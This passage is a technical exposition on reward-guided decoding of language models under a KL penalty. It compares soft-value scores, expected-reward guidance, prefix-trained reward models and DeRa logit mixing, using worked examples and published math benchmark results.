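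When the products differ, their ratio gives the error. In the tree at $w = 5$, a decoder whose score is 0 until the response is finished has a factor of 1 at the root, $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ on the left branch, and $0.05e^5 + 0.95 = 8.37$ on the right branch. The right-hand product is 5.1 times the left-hand one, so the decoder understates the odds of going right by that factor. It goes right half the time instead of 83.5% of the time. For the decoder that used the scores for $w = 1$ at a weight of 10, the products differ by a factor of 483.

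The individual factors need not equal 1. Adding 0.3 to the soft value of both branches, for example, multiplies the factor at the root by $e^{0.3w}$ and divides the factor at each branch by the same amount. The product stays the same, and so do the decoder's probabilities.

A typical language model doesn't allow this freedom, because its softmax gives the end-of-sequence token a positive probability at every step. One candidate is therefore always a finished response, whose score must equal its reward. Adding a constant to only the other candidates' scores would change their probabilities relative to stopping. For such a model, the soft value is the only exact score that matches the reward on finished responses, except that the score of the bare prompt can be anything, since it doesn't affect decoding.

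With the soft value, every $G$ is 1, so $e^{wV_w}$ is a martingale under the base model, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. In the tree at $w = 5$, it starts at 5.01 and moves to 1.65 or 8.37 with equal probability, for an average of 5.01. From 8.37 it moves to 148.4 with probability 0.05 and to 1 with probability 0.95, for an average of 8.37.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* expresses the same property in terms of log-ratios.

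The 2026 paper shows that under the exact optimum, each token's log-ratio of tilted to base probability is $w$ times the change in soft value, and these terms sum to $w\,r(x,y) - \log Z_w(x)$ over the whole response. It warns that an arbitrary scoring model need not satisfy this identity.

A score can also have every $G$ equal to 1 but differ from the true reward on complete responses. It is then the soft value for a different reward, and the decoder samples that reward's tilted distribution exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues call this condition Bellman consistency. They prove that for a consistent score, the bound on the decoder's error depends on the score's distance from the true value but not on the response's length. With other scores, small errors can build up from token to token. Training a network by regression does not by itself make its scores consistent.

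### Conditioning on success

The soft value has a simple form when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in a mathematics problem with a known answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the base model's completion of a prefix succeeds. Then

$$V_w = \frac{1}{w} \log\left(1 - p + p\, e^{w}\right)$$

The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's odds of success by $e^w$. A success rate of 5% becomes 12.5% at $w = 1$ and 99.9% at $w = 10$, as on the right branch of the tree.

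As $w$ grows, the ratio of $M_w$ between two prefixes approaches the ratio of their success probabilities, and the next-token rule becomes

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{success}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{p(x, y_{\le t})}{p(x, y_{<t})}$$

This is Bayes' rule for the base model conditioned on success. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds a decoder directly from it, which is the guided-decoding rule with $\log p$ as the score and a weight of 1.

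At a finite weight, the two rules can differ considerably. Suppose one token leads to success 1% of the time and another 2% of the time. Conditioning on success doubles the second token's odds relative to the first. The soft value raises them by a factor of 1.02 at $w = 1$ and 2.00 at $w = 10$. But if the success rates are one and two in a million, the factor at $w = 10$ is only 1.02, because success is too rare to justify the divergence needed to reach it.

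FUDGE has no adjustable weight, because conditioning on success is equivalent to a reward of 0 for success and minus infinity for failure, and multiplying those rewards by any positive $w$ leaves them unchanged. Yang and Klein point out that scaling their classifier's logits would strengthen the control but depart from the Bayesian formula, so they don't do it. Zhou and colleagues remark that FUDGE does not solve the KL-penalized problem, which is correct for an ordinary 0/1 reward and a finite weight. However, a developer with a good estimate of $p$ can put it into the formula for $V_w$ and get the exact decoder for any $\beta$.

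The classifier has to predict whether the finished text will succeed, not whether the text so far does. Yang and Klein therefore train it on every prefix of each labeled text, giving each prefix the label of the finished text. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which applies FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, notes that this requirement rules out off-the-shelf text classifiers.

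In one experiment, Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. A completion succeeded if it had the right meter and rhyme and ended a sentence after ten syllables. They trained three small classifiers on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, so the classifiers estimated how likely the base model's own completions were to succeed, as the formula requires. The base model never succeeded on the 154 test couplets. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, though FUDGE's text was less fluent than the base model's by automatic measures.

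The decoder was still approximate, because adding the three log-probabilities assumes that the three properties are independent given the prefix, and because the method considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step before sampling from the top 10.

### Learning the soft value for many values of beta

For a reward with more than two levels, a single success probability isn't enough to compute the prefix score. One option is to train a network to predict $e^{wr}$ from each prefix, but the network must be retrained for each new weight. The training targets also vary widely. With rewards between 0 and 1, they range from 1 to about 22,000 at $w = 10$. Zhang suggests dividing the targets by their largest possible value, which keeps them at most 1, but rare high rewards can still determine the average.

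Zhou and colleagues avoid retraining by learning the whole distribution of final rewards. For each prefix and candidate token, their network predicts the probability of each reward if the base model writes the rest. This distribution doesn't depend on $\beta$. At decoding time, the method averages $e^{wr}$ over the predicted rewards, using whatever $w$ the user chooses, so the same network can serve $\beta = 1$ for one request and $\beta = 0.1$ for the next. On the right branch of the tree, the network would need to learn only that the reward is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which is enough to compute all the soft values in the table.

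For 0/1 rewards, the network outputs one probability and trains on the usual binary classification loss. For other rewards, it divides the reward range into bins and predicts a probability for each bin.

The completions used for training must come from the base model, because the soft value averages over those. But the prefixes should resemble the ones the guided decoder will reach, which may be rare under the base model. The training procedure therefore picks a random position in the response, uses the current guided decoder to write up to that point and uses the base model to finish. It adds the resulting reward to the data for every later prefix, retrains the network and repeats with the improved decoder. In the experiments, the gains stopped after two rounds.

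Zhou and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the optimal objective goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, if the network can represent the true reward distribution. The version they analyze also picks a random token at the switching point, to explore choices the decoder would otherwise avoid.

With a 1-billion-parameter value network and $\beta = 0.1$, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 69.1% to 78.4%, at a divergence of 2.65 nats. On the harder MATH problems, a value network of the same size raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 2 points. These rewards were all 0 or 1, so a single probability describes their whole distribution. The comparison therefore tests only the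 choice of loss, not how well the histograms work for rewards with more than two possible values.

Errors in the learned distribution matter more at large weights. If the network estimates the chance of a reward of 1 on the right branch as 0.04 instead of 0.05, its estimate of $M_w$ is 1.6% too low at $w = 1$ and 20% too low at $w = 10$. For 0/1 rewards, the error can't exceed the relative error in $p$, so it levels off at 20%. This agrees with the theory of Zhou and colleagues, where the bound for such rewards doesn't grow exponentially with $w$, though the general bound can.

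The implementation also doesn't sample from the tilted distribution exactly. It scores only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the evaluations used a temperature of 0.8 with a cutoff on improbable tokens. The training set leaves out questions on which all 16 sampled answers were right or all were wrong. For a question the base model solves 5% of the time, this raises the expected success rate in the retained data to about 9%.

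In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score for a single $\beta$. They train a small language model by reinforcement learning while adding its log-probabilities to those of a frozen larger model. They prove that if the combined model reaches the KL-penalized optimum, the small model's log-probabilities equal the soft values divided by $\beta$, for a suitably adjusted reward with the same optimum. The score then already includes the factor $1/\beta$, so the decoder adds the score with a weight of 1.

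Training may not reach that optimum, because its penalty measures divergence from the combined model at the start of training, not from the frozen model alone. Kim and colleagues can't check the equality directly, but they found that the small model assigned higher total log-probabilities to correct GSM8K answers than to incorrect ones, and that training widened the gap. This supports the view that the small model learned to rank finished answers by reward. An exact decoder also needs the differences between scores to be the right size, because they determine the probabilities at every prefix.

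## Scores used in place of the soft value: expected reward and reward models applied to prefixes

The soft value is awkward to use as a prefix score because it changes with the guidance weight $w$ and rare completions can dominate any estimate of it. Most published decoders therefore use a simpler score. Some take the average reward of the base model's completions, and others apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. Either score can be used in the guided-decoding rule, but $w$ then generally no longer equals $1/\beta$ for the KL-penalized training objective.

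### Expected-reward guidance

The expected-reward value of a prefix is the plain average of the reward over the base model's completions:

$$V_0(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

It is the limit of the soft value $V_w$ as $w$ goes to zero, hence the subscript. Mudgal and colleagues use it as the score in Controlled Decoding. They pose a separate problem at every prefix, which is to find the next-token distribution that maximizes

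$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\left[V_0(x, y_{\le t})\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Their Theorem 2.1 gives the unique solution:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{w V_0(x, y_{\le t})}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The proof for the tilted distribution also works here, with single tokens in place of whole responses and $V_0$ in place of the reward. So $w = 1/\beta$ holds exactly, but for a problem that covers only one token at a time. The first term is the expected reward if the base model writes everything after this token, although the decoder will in fact steer the later tokens too. The penalty covers only the divergence at this token. Mudgal and colleagues remark that their token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem behind reinforcement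 learning from human feedback.

With accurate scores, a decoder that uses the one-step solutions does at least as well as the base model on the KL-penalized objective for whole responses with $\beta = 1/w$, though it may fall far short of the optimum. At each prefix, keeping the base model's distribution would leave the average of $V_0$ unchanged and give zero divergence, so the maximizer must raise that average by at least $\beta$ times the divergence at that step. Over a response, the changes in $V_0$ add up to the change in expected reward, and the divergences add up to the KL divergence from the base model.

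Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) go further in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, claiming in Proposition 3.1 that the same formula maximizes expected reward over whole responses within a KL limit. Zhou and colleagues dispute this, and their two-branch tree is a counterexample. Han and colleagues assume that the base model needs only a small change, and the formula is close to the exact one when the weight is small.

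Both groups fit the score by regression. In one version of Controlled Decoding, every prefix of a sampled response gets the final reward as its training target. The conditional average minimizes squared error, so the network learns $V_0$ as long as the responses come from the base model. In the other version, the target for a prefix is the average of the network's own scores for the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. That version can learn from responses sampled from any model. Han and colleagues blend the two kinds of target, a method known as TD($\lambda$).

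### The size of the gap

Expanding the soft value in powers of $w$ shows what the expected reward leaves out:

$$V_w = V_0 + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r) + \frac{w^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r - V_0)^3\big] + \dots$$

The variance and the other averages are over the base model's completions of the prefix. The gap therefore grows with the weight and with the uncertainty about the final reward. On the right branch of the tree, where 5% of completions have reward 1 and the rest 0, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475. At $w = 1$, the first two terms sum to 0.074 and the first three to 0.081, while the soft value is 0.082. At $w = 5$, the series no longer converges, and the soft value is 0.42, more than eight times the mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma limits the gap to $w/8$.

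The gap between the soft value and the expected reward has no effect if it is the same for every candidate token, because the local normalizer cancels it. Suppose the base model wrote exactly 20 tokens, each independent of the others, and the reward counted the appearances of one word. The next token would then not affect the distribution of later rewards, so all candidates would have the same gap and expected-reward guidance would be exact. Expected-reward guidance becomes inaccurate when some candidates leave more uncertainty about later rewards than others.

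When the reward is either 0 or 1, the errors can go in either direction. If two tokens lead to success with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, expected-reward guidance multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by $e^{w(p_2 - p_1)}$, while the exact factor is close to $p_2/p_1$ unless success is very rare.

| Success rates of the two tokens | Exact factor at $w = 10$ | Expected-reward factor at $w = 10$ |
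|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| 10% and 20% | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| 50% and 90% | 1.80 | 54.6 |
| 90% and 95% | 1.06 | 1.65 |

Expected-reward guidance steers too weakly when success is rare and too strongly when it is common. It roughly agrees with soft-value guidance when success rates are near $1/w$. On problems that the base model usually solves, expected-reward guidance with a large weight therefore diverges from the base model over differences that hardly matter.

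### The two-branch tree under both scores

The tree shows the effect on whole responses. Every response in the left branch has a reward of 0.1, and the base model takes each branch half the time. The expected-reward decoder scores the left branch 0.10 and the right branch 0.05 at every guidance weight, and uses the true reward at the last step.

| $w$ | Expected reward: probability of right | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Soft value: probability of right | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
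|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.112 | 0.02 | 0.496 | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.438 | 0.444 | 1.02 | 0.835 | 0.757 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.439 | 1.16 | 0.9975 | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.168 | 0.65 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.69 |

At $w = 1$ the expected-reward decoder and the exact decoder are nearly identical. At $w = 5$ the expected-reward decoder has a mean reward of 0.444 and a KL divergence from the base model of 1.02 nats, while the exact decoder has a mean reward of 0.757 and a divergence of 2.17 nats. The expected-reward decoder therefore stays closer to the base model than its weight implies. It also gets less reward for its divergence, since an exact decoder with the same divergence, at a weight of about 3.7, has a mean reward of 0.490.

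Raising the weight doesn't close the gap. The expected-reward decoder's mean reward peaks at about 0.466 near $w = 6.6$ and then falls, because the decoder puts less and less probability on the branch that holds the best response. Its reward-KL curve, which plots mean reward against divergence as the weight varies, bends back on itself.

Zhou and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the expected-reward decoder always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact decoder always goes right and earns 1 (Theorem 4.1). In the same limit, the divergence approaches $\ln(1/p_L)$ for the expected-reward decoder and $\ln(1/p_R)$ for the exact one, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities for the two branches (Theorem 4.2). They infer that expected-reward guidance can earn less reward and diverge more than exact decoding.

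Those limits count only the choice of branch. After going right, the exact decoder must also produce a completion that the base model writes with probability 1/20, which adds $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats. With even odds between the branches, the full limits are 0.69 nats for the expected-reward decoder and 3.69 for the exact one. The expected-reward decoder diverges more in the limit only if the base model goes left with probability below 1/21. Comparing the decoders at equal divergence makes a clearer case against the expected-reward decoder on this tree. At 0.69 nats, an exact decoder gets a reward of 0.396, while the expected-reward decoder gets 0.1.

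### Measurements on math problems

Zhou and colleagues also tested expected-reward guidance on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. The table compares it with their own method for two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, again at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Expected reward: accuracy | KL (nats) | Soft value: accuracy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 6.39 | 78.4% | 2.65 |
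| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 7.43 | 85.1% | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 15.27 | 27.1% | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 26.8 | 46.7% | 8.69 |

The soft value had higher accuracy in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points. The method of Zhou and colleagues also differs from Controlled Decoding in its loss function and in collecting new data as the decoder improves, and in their ablations each of those changes raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The accuracies alone are therefore weak evidence about which score is better.

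The divergences are much stronger evidence, since the divergence under expected-reward guidance was two to three times as large. Zhou and colleagues also varied the guidance weight $1/\beta$ on held-out GSM8K problems. As the weight increased, the expected-reward decoder's divergence rose steeply, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model. The soft-value decoder's divergence rose slowly, and its accuracy depended much less on the exact weight.

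This pattern is expected in theory for 0/1 rewards. As $w$ grows, an exact decoder approaches the base model conditioned on success, so its divergence from the base model is at most $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is the base model's probability of success. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, the divergence is at most 0.69 nats at any weight. This bound doesn't apply to expected-reward guidance. As $w$ grows, that method picks the highest-scoring token at every step, and its divergence approaches the negative log-probability of the resulting response under the base model. If the response has 200 tokens with a base probability of 0.5 each, the divergence approaches 139 nats.

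The soft-value decoder was not exact either. If a base model solves 69.1% of problems on average, an exact decoder at $w = 10$ can diverge from it by at most about 2.1 nats on average, but the measured divergence was 2.65 nats. Errors in the learned scores probably caused part of the excess, and the sampling temperature and the cutoff on improbable tokens may have added to it.

Expected-reward guidance did just as well on another of their tasks. A star graph has several paths leading out from a central node, and the model must write the path to a given goal. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick the first node at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths they are right a fifth of the time. Neither REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, nor training on preferred and rejected paths fixed this. Both kinds of guided decoding brought accuracy close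 to 100%. The first node determines the outcome, so the completions of each candidate either all succeed or all fail. Their rewards therefore have zero variance, and the soft value equals the expected reward.

### Why developers still use the expected reward

The expected reward doesn't depend on $w$, so the same network, trained by ordinary regression, can be used at every guidance weight. The expected reward is also linear in the reward, which lets Han and colleagues train a separate scorer for each reward and add the scores at decoding time in whatever proportions the user wants.

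Soft values don't add in this way. Two rewards that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability each have a soft value of 0.62 at $w = 1$. If the two always agree, the soft value of their sum is 1.43. If they always disagree, the sum is always 1, and so is its soft value. Adding the separate soft values gives 1.24 in both cases. Exact decoding for a combination of rewards therefore requires information about how they vary together.

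Han and colleagues tested their method on summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. GPT-4 preferred these summaries to those of a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 60% of the time. It preferred them to the best of 128 sampled responses 49% of the time, and the method used less than a sixth of the computation of best-of-128 sampling. To save computation, the decoder scored only the most probable tokens at each step. It used the average of those scores as an approximation for all the other tokens, which kept rare tokens available.

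Mudgal and colleagues had mixed results with token-by-token guidance. When the reward was response length, it gained more reward per nat than models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. On helpful and harmless dialogue, it gained little over the trained models. The scorers were weak on that task. They picked the response people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Using the same scores to select among blocks of up to 32 tokens worked much better, but that method has no guidance weight.

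$V_0$ averages over one model's completions, so changing the base model should in principle require a new scorer. But Mudgal and colleagues swapped in two other PaLM 2 models without retraining the scorer and still matched best-of-n.

### Averaging over better completions

Some researchers trace the weakness of $V_0$ to the base model's completions, since a steered model will write better ones. They average the reward over completions from an improved model instead. Let $m_u$ be the average reward when the exact decoder with weight $u$ writes the rest of the response. The derivative of $\log M_w$ with respect to $w$ is $m_w$, and integrating it gives

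$$V_w = \frac{1}{w}\int_0^w m_u \, du$$

The soft value is therefore the average of $m_u$ over all weights from 0 to $w$. Because $m_u$ never falls as $u$ rises, $V_w$ lies between $m_0$, the expected reward under the base model, and $m_w$, the expected reward under the steered model. On the right branch at $w = 5$, the soft value is 0.42, the base model's average is 0.05 and the steered model's is 0.89. A score taken from the steered model's completions overestimates the soft value because it leaves out the steered model's divergence from the base model.

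*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model already trained on the reward. To score a candidate token, the method completes the response with this aligned model and applies the reward model to the result. It then uses the scores to reweight the aligned model rather than the original one, so there are two weights, one from training and one from decoding. If the aligned model were the exact optimum for weight $w_0$ and the decoder added an exact tilt with weight $w_1$, the result would be the tilted distribution for $w_0 + w_1$. For example, training with $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to $w_0 = 10$, so adding $w_1 = 1$ would give an overall weight of 11 and an overall KL coefficient of about 0.091.

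Their score replaces the average of $m_u$ between $w_0$ and $w_0 + w_1$ with its value at $w_0$. This is accurate if the added weight $w_1$ is small. Chakraborty and colleagues set $w_1$ to 1, and whether this is small depends on the scale of the reward.

The method's divergence from the original model is provably at most $(w_0 + T w_1)\, r_{\max}$, where $T$ is the length of the response and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. For a 500-token response, an added weight $w_1$ of 1 and rewards up to 1, the bound exceeds 500 nats, so it does little to limit divergence in practice. In three tests, GPT-4 rated the method's responses at least as good as those of the aligned model alone 70% to 77% of the time, and at least as good as those of Controlled Decoding 65% to 67% of the time. The Controlled Decoding baseline was an approximation without a trained scorer. The method also takes a lot of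 computation, since a 200-token response with 10 candidates per step requires 2,000 completions.

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) improve the scorer in rounds. They sample four responses per prompt from the base model and train a scorer on the final rewards. They then sample new responses with the guided decoder at $w = 2$ and retrain. Retraining raised the average reward of guided search from 2.8 to 3.1 on dialogues and from 4.25 to 4.3 on summaries. When they sampled with a guidance weight instead of searching, their summaries earned a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8 nats, while expected-reward methods stayed below 3.2.

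Retraining changes the effective weight. In the tree at $w = 5$, a second round would raise the right branch's score from 0.05 to 0.89. The decoder would then go right 98% of the time, more often than the exact 83.5%, and earn 0.871 at 2.86 nats. This is much better than the first round, but it overshoots, behaving roughly like an exact decoder with a weight of 6. Zhou and colleagues avoid the overshoot by having the guided decoder write only the prefixes and the base model write the completions.

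The meaning of $w$ in Liu and colleagues' procedure is also ambiguous, because their equations reweight the original base model in every round, whereas their algorithm replaces the base model with the guided one after each round. Under the algorithm, the weights would add up across rounds, so two rounds at $w = 2$ would approximate an exact decoder at $w = 4$.

### Reward models applied to unfinished text

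The easiest option is to apply an existing reward model to each partial response instead of using a separate scorer. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) does this by applying the guided-decoding rule to the most probable tokens at each step, with the reward model's output as the score. The greedy version then takes the token with the highest resulting probability. It raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4 evaluations rated its responses as better or tied 64.33% of the time. The percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

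The method remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran it with weights of 0.5 and 1.0 and 25 candidates per step.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in Theorem 1 of *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give arbitrary scores to prefixes. Any function that scores the complete responses correctly minimizes the training loss, whatever scores it gives to prefixes.

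In their extreme example, the reward model returns zero for every unfinished response, so guided decoding follows the base model until the last token, whatever the weight. In the tree at $w = 5$, this decoder earns 0.493 at 1.15 nats, more than expected-reward guidance, because the choice between good and bad completions is made entirely at the tree's last step. In ordinary text the last token usually just ends the response, so steering it alone would change very little.

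The theorem describes only what training permits. In practice, a trained reward model probably scores a prefix roughly as if the text ended there, because the model is a smooth function of its input and half a reply often looks like a short reply. This score can be informative, for example when the response has already become rude, but it can mislead when the prefix is a good opening to a long argument, which would be a poor complete answer.

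*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) doesn't have this flaw, although Rashid and colleagues say it does. Deng and Raffel train their reward model to predict the final label from every prefix of each training text. With enough data, it learns the average label of the training texts that begin with a given prefix. This is an expected reward, except that the continuations come from the training texts instead of the base model.

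### Reward models trained on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose a different remedy, which keeps the usual training on preferences. For every length $i$, they cut the preferred and rejected responses to their first $i$ tokens and train the reward model to score the preferred response's prefix higher. If the trained model scores one prefix $d$ higher than another, $\sigma(d)$ is the probability that a response beginning with the first would be preferred to a response beginning with the second, given the responses and judgments in the data.

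Their Theorem 3 relates the decoder to KL-penalized training. For each length $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the tilted distribution over prefixes of that length, with the prefix score $s$ as the reward:

$$\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le i} \mid x)\, e^{w s(x, y_{\le i})}$$

Each $\pi_i$ is the optimum of a KL-penalized problem with $\beta = 1/w$. The theorem states that the decoder's next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two of them:

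$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{<i} \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the ratio reduces to the guided-decoding rule. This holds for any prefix score, including the output of a reward model trained only on complete responses. If $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i-1}$ described the same distribution over whole responses, summing $\pi_i$ over the last token would give $\pi_{i-1}$, and the ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability. In general they do not, so the local normalizer has to rescale the ratios at each prefix to make them sum to one. This mismatch is why the decoder fails the exactness test from the previous section.

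So $w$ is the inverse KL coefficient in a series of problems, one for each length, but the decoder solves none of them for complete responses. With the scores of Rashid and colleagues, $w$ still has a local meaning as the power to which the decoder raises the odds of winning a comparison. If responses that begin with token A win 73% of comparisons against those that begin with token B, the odds of winning are 2.7 to 1. The decoder then multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by 2.7 at $w = 1$ and by 7.4 at $w = 2$. With an off-the-shelf reward model, $w$ lacks even this local meaning and is only a multiplier on the score.

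Zhou and colleagues showed that a network can learn to estimate the exact next-token probabilities, although Rashid and colleagues had earlier called the ratio an unavoidable drawback of a tractable method.

Training the reward model on prefixes improved on ARGS in 2024. On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large, the average reward was 1.57 for ARGS, 2.06 for the prefix-trained reward model with the same greedy decoding, and 2.36 with sampling. A model trained with PPO reached 2.41. On dialogues with Llama 2 7B, ARGS scored −0.97 and the prefix-trained reward model −0.88, a difference within the margin of error. Best-of-n with 10 samples scored much higher, at 0.17.

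### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a fault in the method they had published a year earlier. A prefix's score depends on how often its continuations in the data are poor. In their example, the best response beats response B, and B beats two poor responses that share a prefix with the best one. The shared prefix therefore wins only one of three comparisons with B's prefix, so its score is lower by $\ln 2$. At $w = 1$ the decoder halves its odds, although it is the only way to reach the best response.

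They raise a similar objection to Controlled Decoding. Suppose one prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the decoder favors the second prefix and may miss the best response. Whether that is a mistake depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. The soft value of the first prefix exceeds 4 only when $w$ is above about 0.34, or $\beta$ is below about 3. With a larger $\beta$, the KL penalty for steering toward the 6 keeps the first prefix's soft value below 4, so the second prefix is better.

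Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix score should not depend on the base model, and they score each prefix by the reward of its best completion. This is the limit of the soft value as $w$ grows, so it is the right score only for a decoder that does not penalize divergence from the base model. At a finite weight it can be far too high. If one completion in a million has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the best-completion score is 1, while the soft value at $w = 10$ is 0.002.

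Training for this score alternates between fitting the network to human preferences between complete responses and moving each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. The network scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, whereas the earlier methods run a reward model once per candidate.

With the new score, generating 100 summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 5 minutes, compared with 29 to 32 minutes for ARGS, Controlled Decoding and the group's 2024 method. The average reward was 2.05, the same as PPO's and higher than the 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 1.56 for the 2024 method. However, these comparisons don't hold the divergence equal, so they don't show whether the new score gains more reward per nat or simply moves the model further from its original distribution.

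## Changing the KL coefficient after training by mixing two models' logits

A model trained to the optimum on a reward gives the soft value for one guidance weight $w$, because its log-ratio to the base model at each token is $w$ times the change in soft value. A developer who has both models can therefore steer the base model without a separate scorer. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this log-ratio to approximate models trained with other KL coefficients. Its method, DeRa, mixes the two models' logits in a proportion that the user can change for each request.

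### Geometric mixtures

Let $\pi_{w_0}$ be the aligned model, trained with KL coefficient $\beta_0 = 1/w_0$. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

$$e^{w_0 r(x,y)} = Z_{w_0}(x)\, \frac{\pi_{w_0}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Raising both sides to a power $\lambda$ turns the left side into $e^{\lambda w_0 r}$, the factor for a guidance weight of $\lambda w_0$. Multiplying by the base probability and renormalizing gives the tilted distribution for that weight. The factor $Z_{w_0}^\lambda$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels:

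$$\pi_{\lambda w_0}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{w_0}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{w_0}(y' \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two models, and its KL coefficient is $\beta_0/\lambda$. It equals the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda = 1$. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, setting $\lambda = 2$ gives the optimum for $\beta = 0.05$. In the earlier example with three responses, squaring the probabilities for $w = 1$, dividing by the base probabilities and renormalizing gives the probabilities for $w = 2$, which are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

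Real training stops short of the optimum, but the identity still holds for a different reward. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward $\beta_0 \log(\pi_{w_0}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The geometric mixture is therefore the optimal policy for the reward the aligned model has implicitly learned, including any errors in that reward.

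### Mixing one token at a time

The denominator is a sum over all responses, so DeRa applies the same formula to the next token instead:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{w_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax removes. If $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{w_0}$ are the two models' logits, the rule becomes

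$$\hat\pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{w_0} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Running both models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for decoding.

If the aligned model is optimal, DeRa is the guided-decoding rule with $V_{w_0}$ as the score and $\lambda w_0$ as the weight. It raises the weight without recomputing the soft values. The earlier decoder that used the soft values for $w = 1$ with a weight of 10 is equivalent to DeRa with $\lambda = 10$.

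### The Rényi form of the normalizer

The Rényi divergence of order $\lambda$ between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_\lambda(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1} \log \sum_v P(v)^\lambda\, Q(v)^{1-\lambda}$$

For positive $\lambda$, the Rényi divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It never decreases as $\lambda$ increases, and it approaches the KL divergence as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If $P$ is the aligned model's next-token distribution and $Q$ is the base model's, the sum in this definition is DeRa's local normalizer. The log of the local normalizer at a prefix is therefore $(\lambda - 1)$ times the Rényi divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix.

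The denominator of the geometric mixture has the same form, with whole responses in place of tokens. Multiplying DeRa's next-token probabilities over a response and dividing by the exact probability gives

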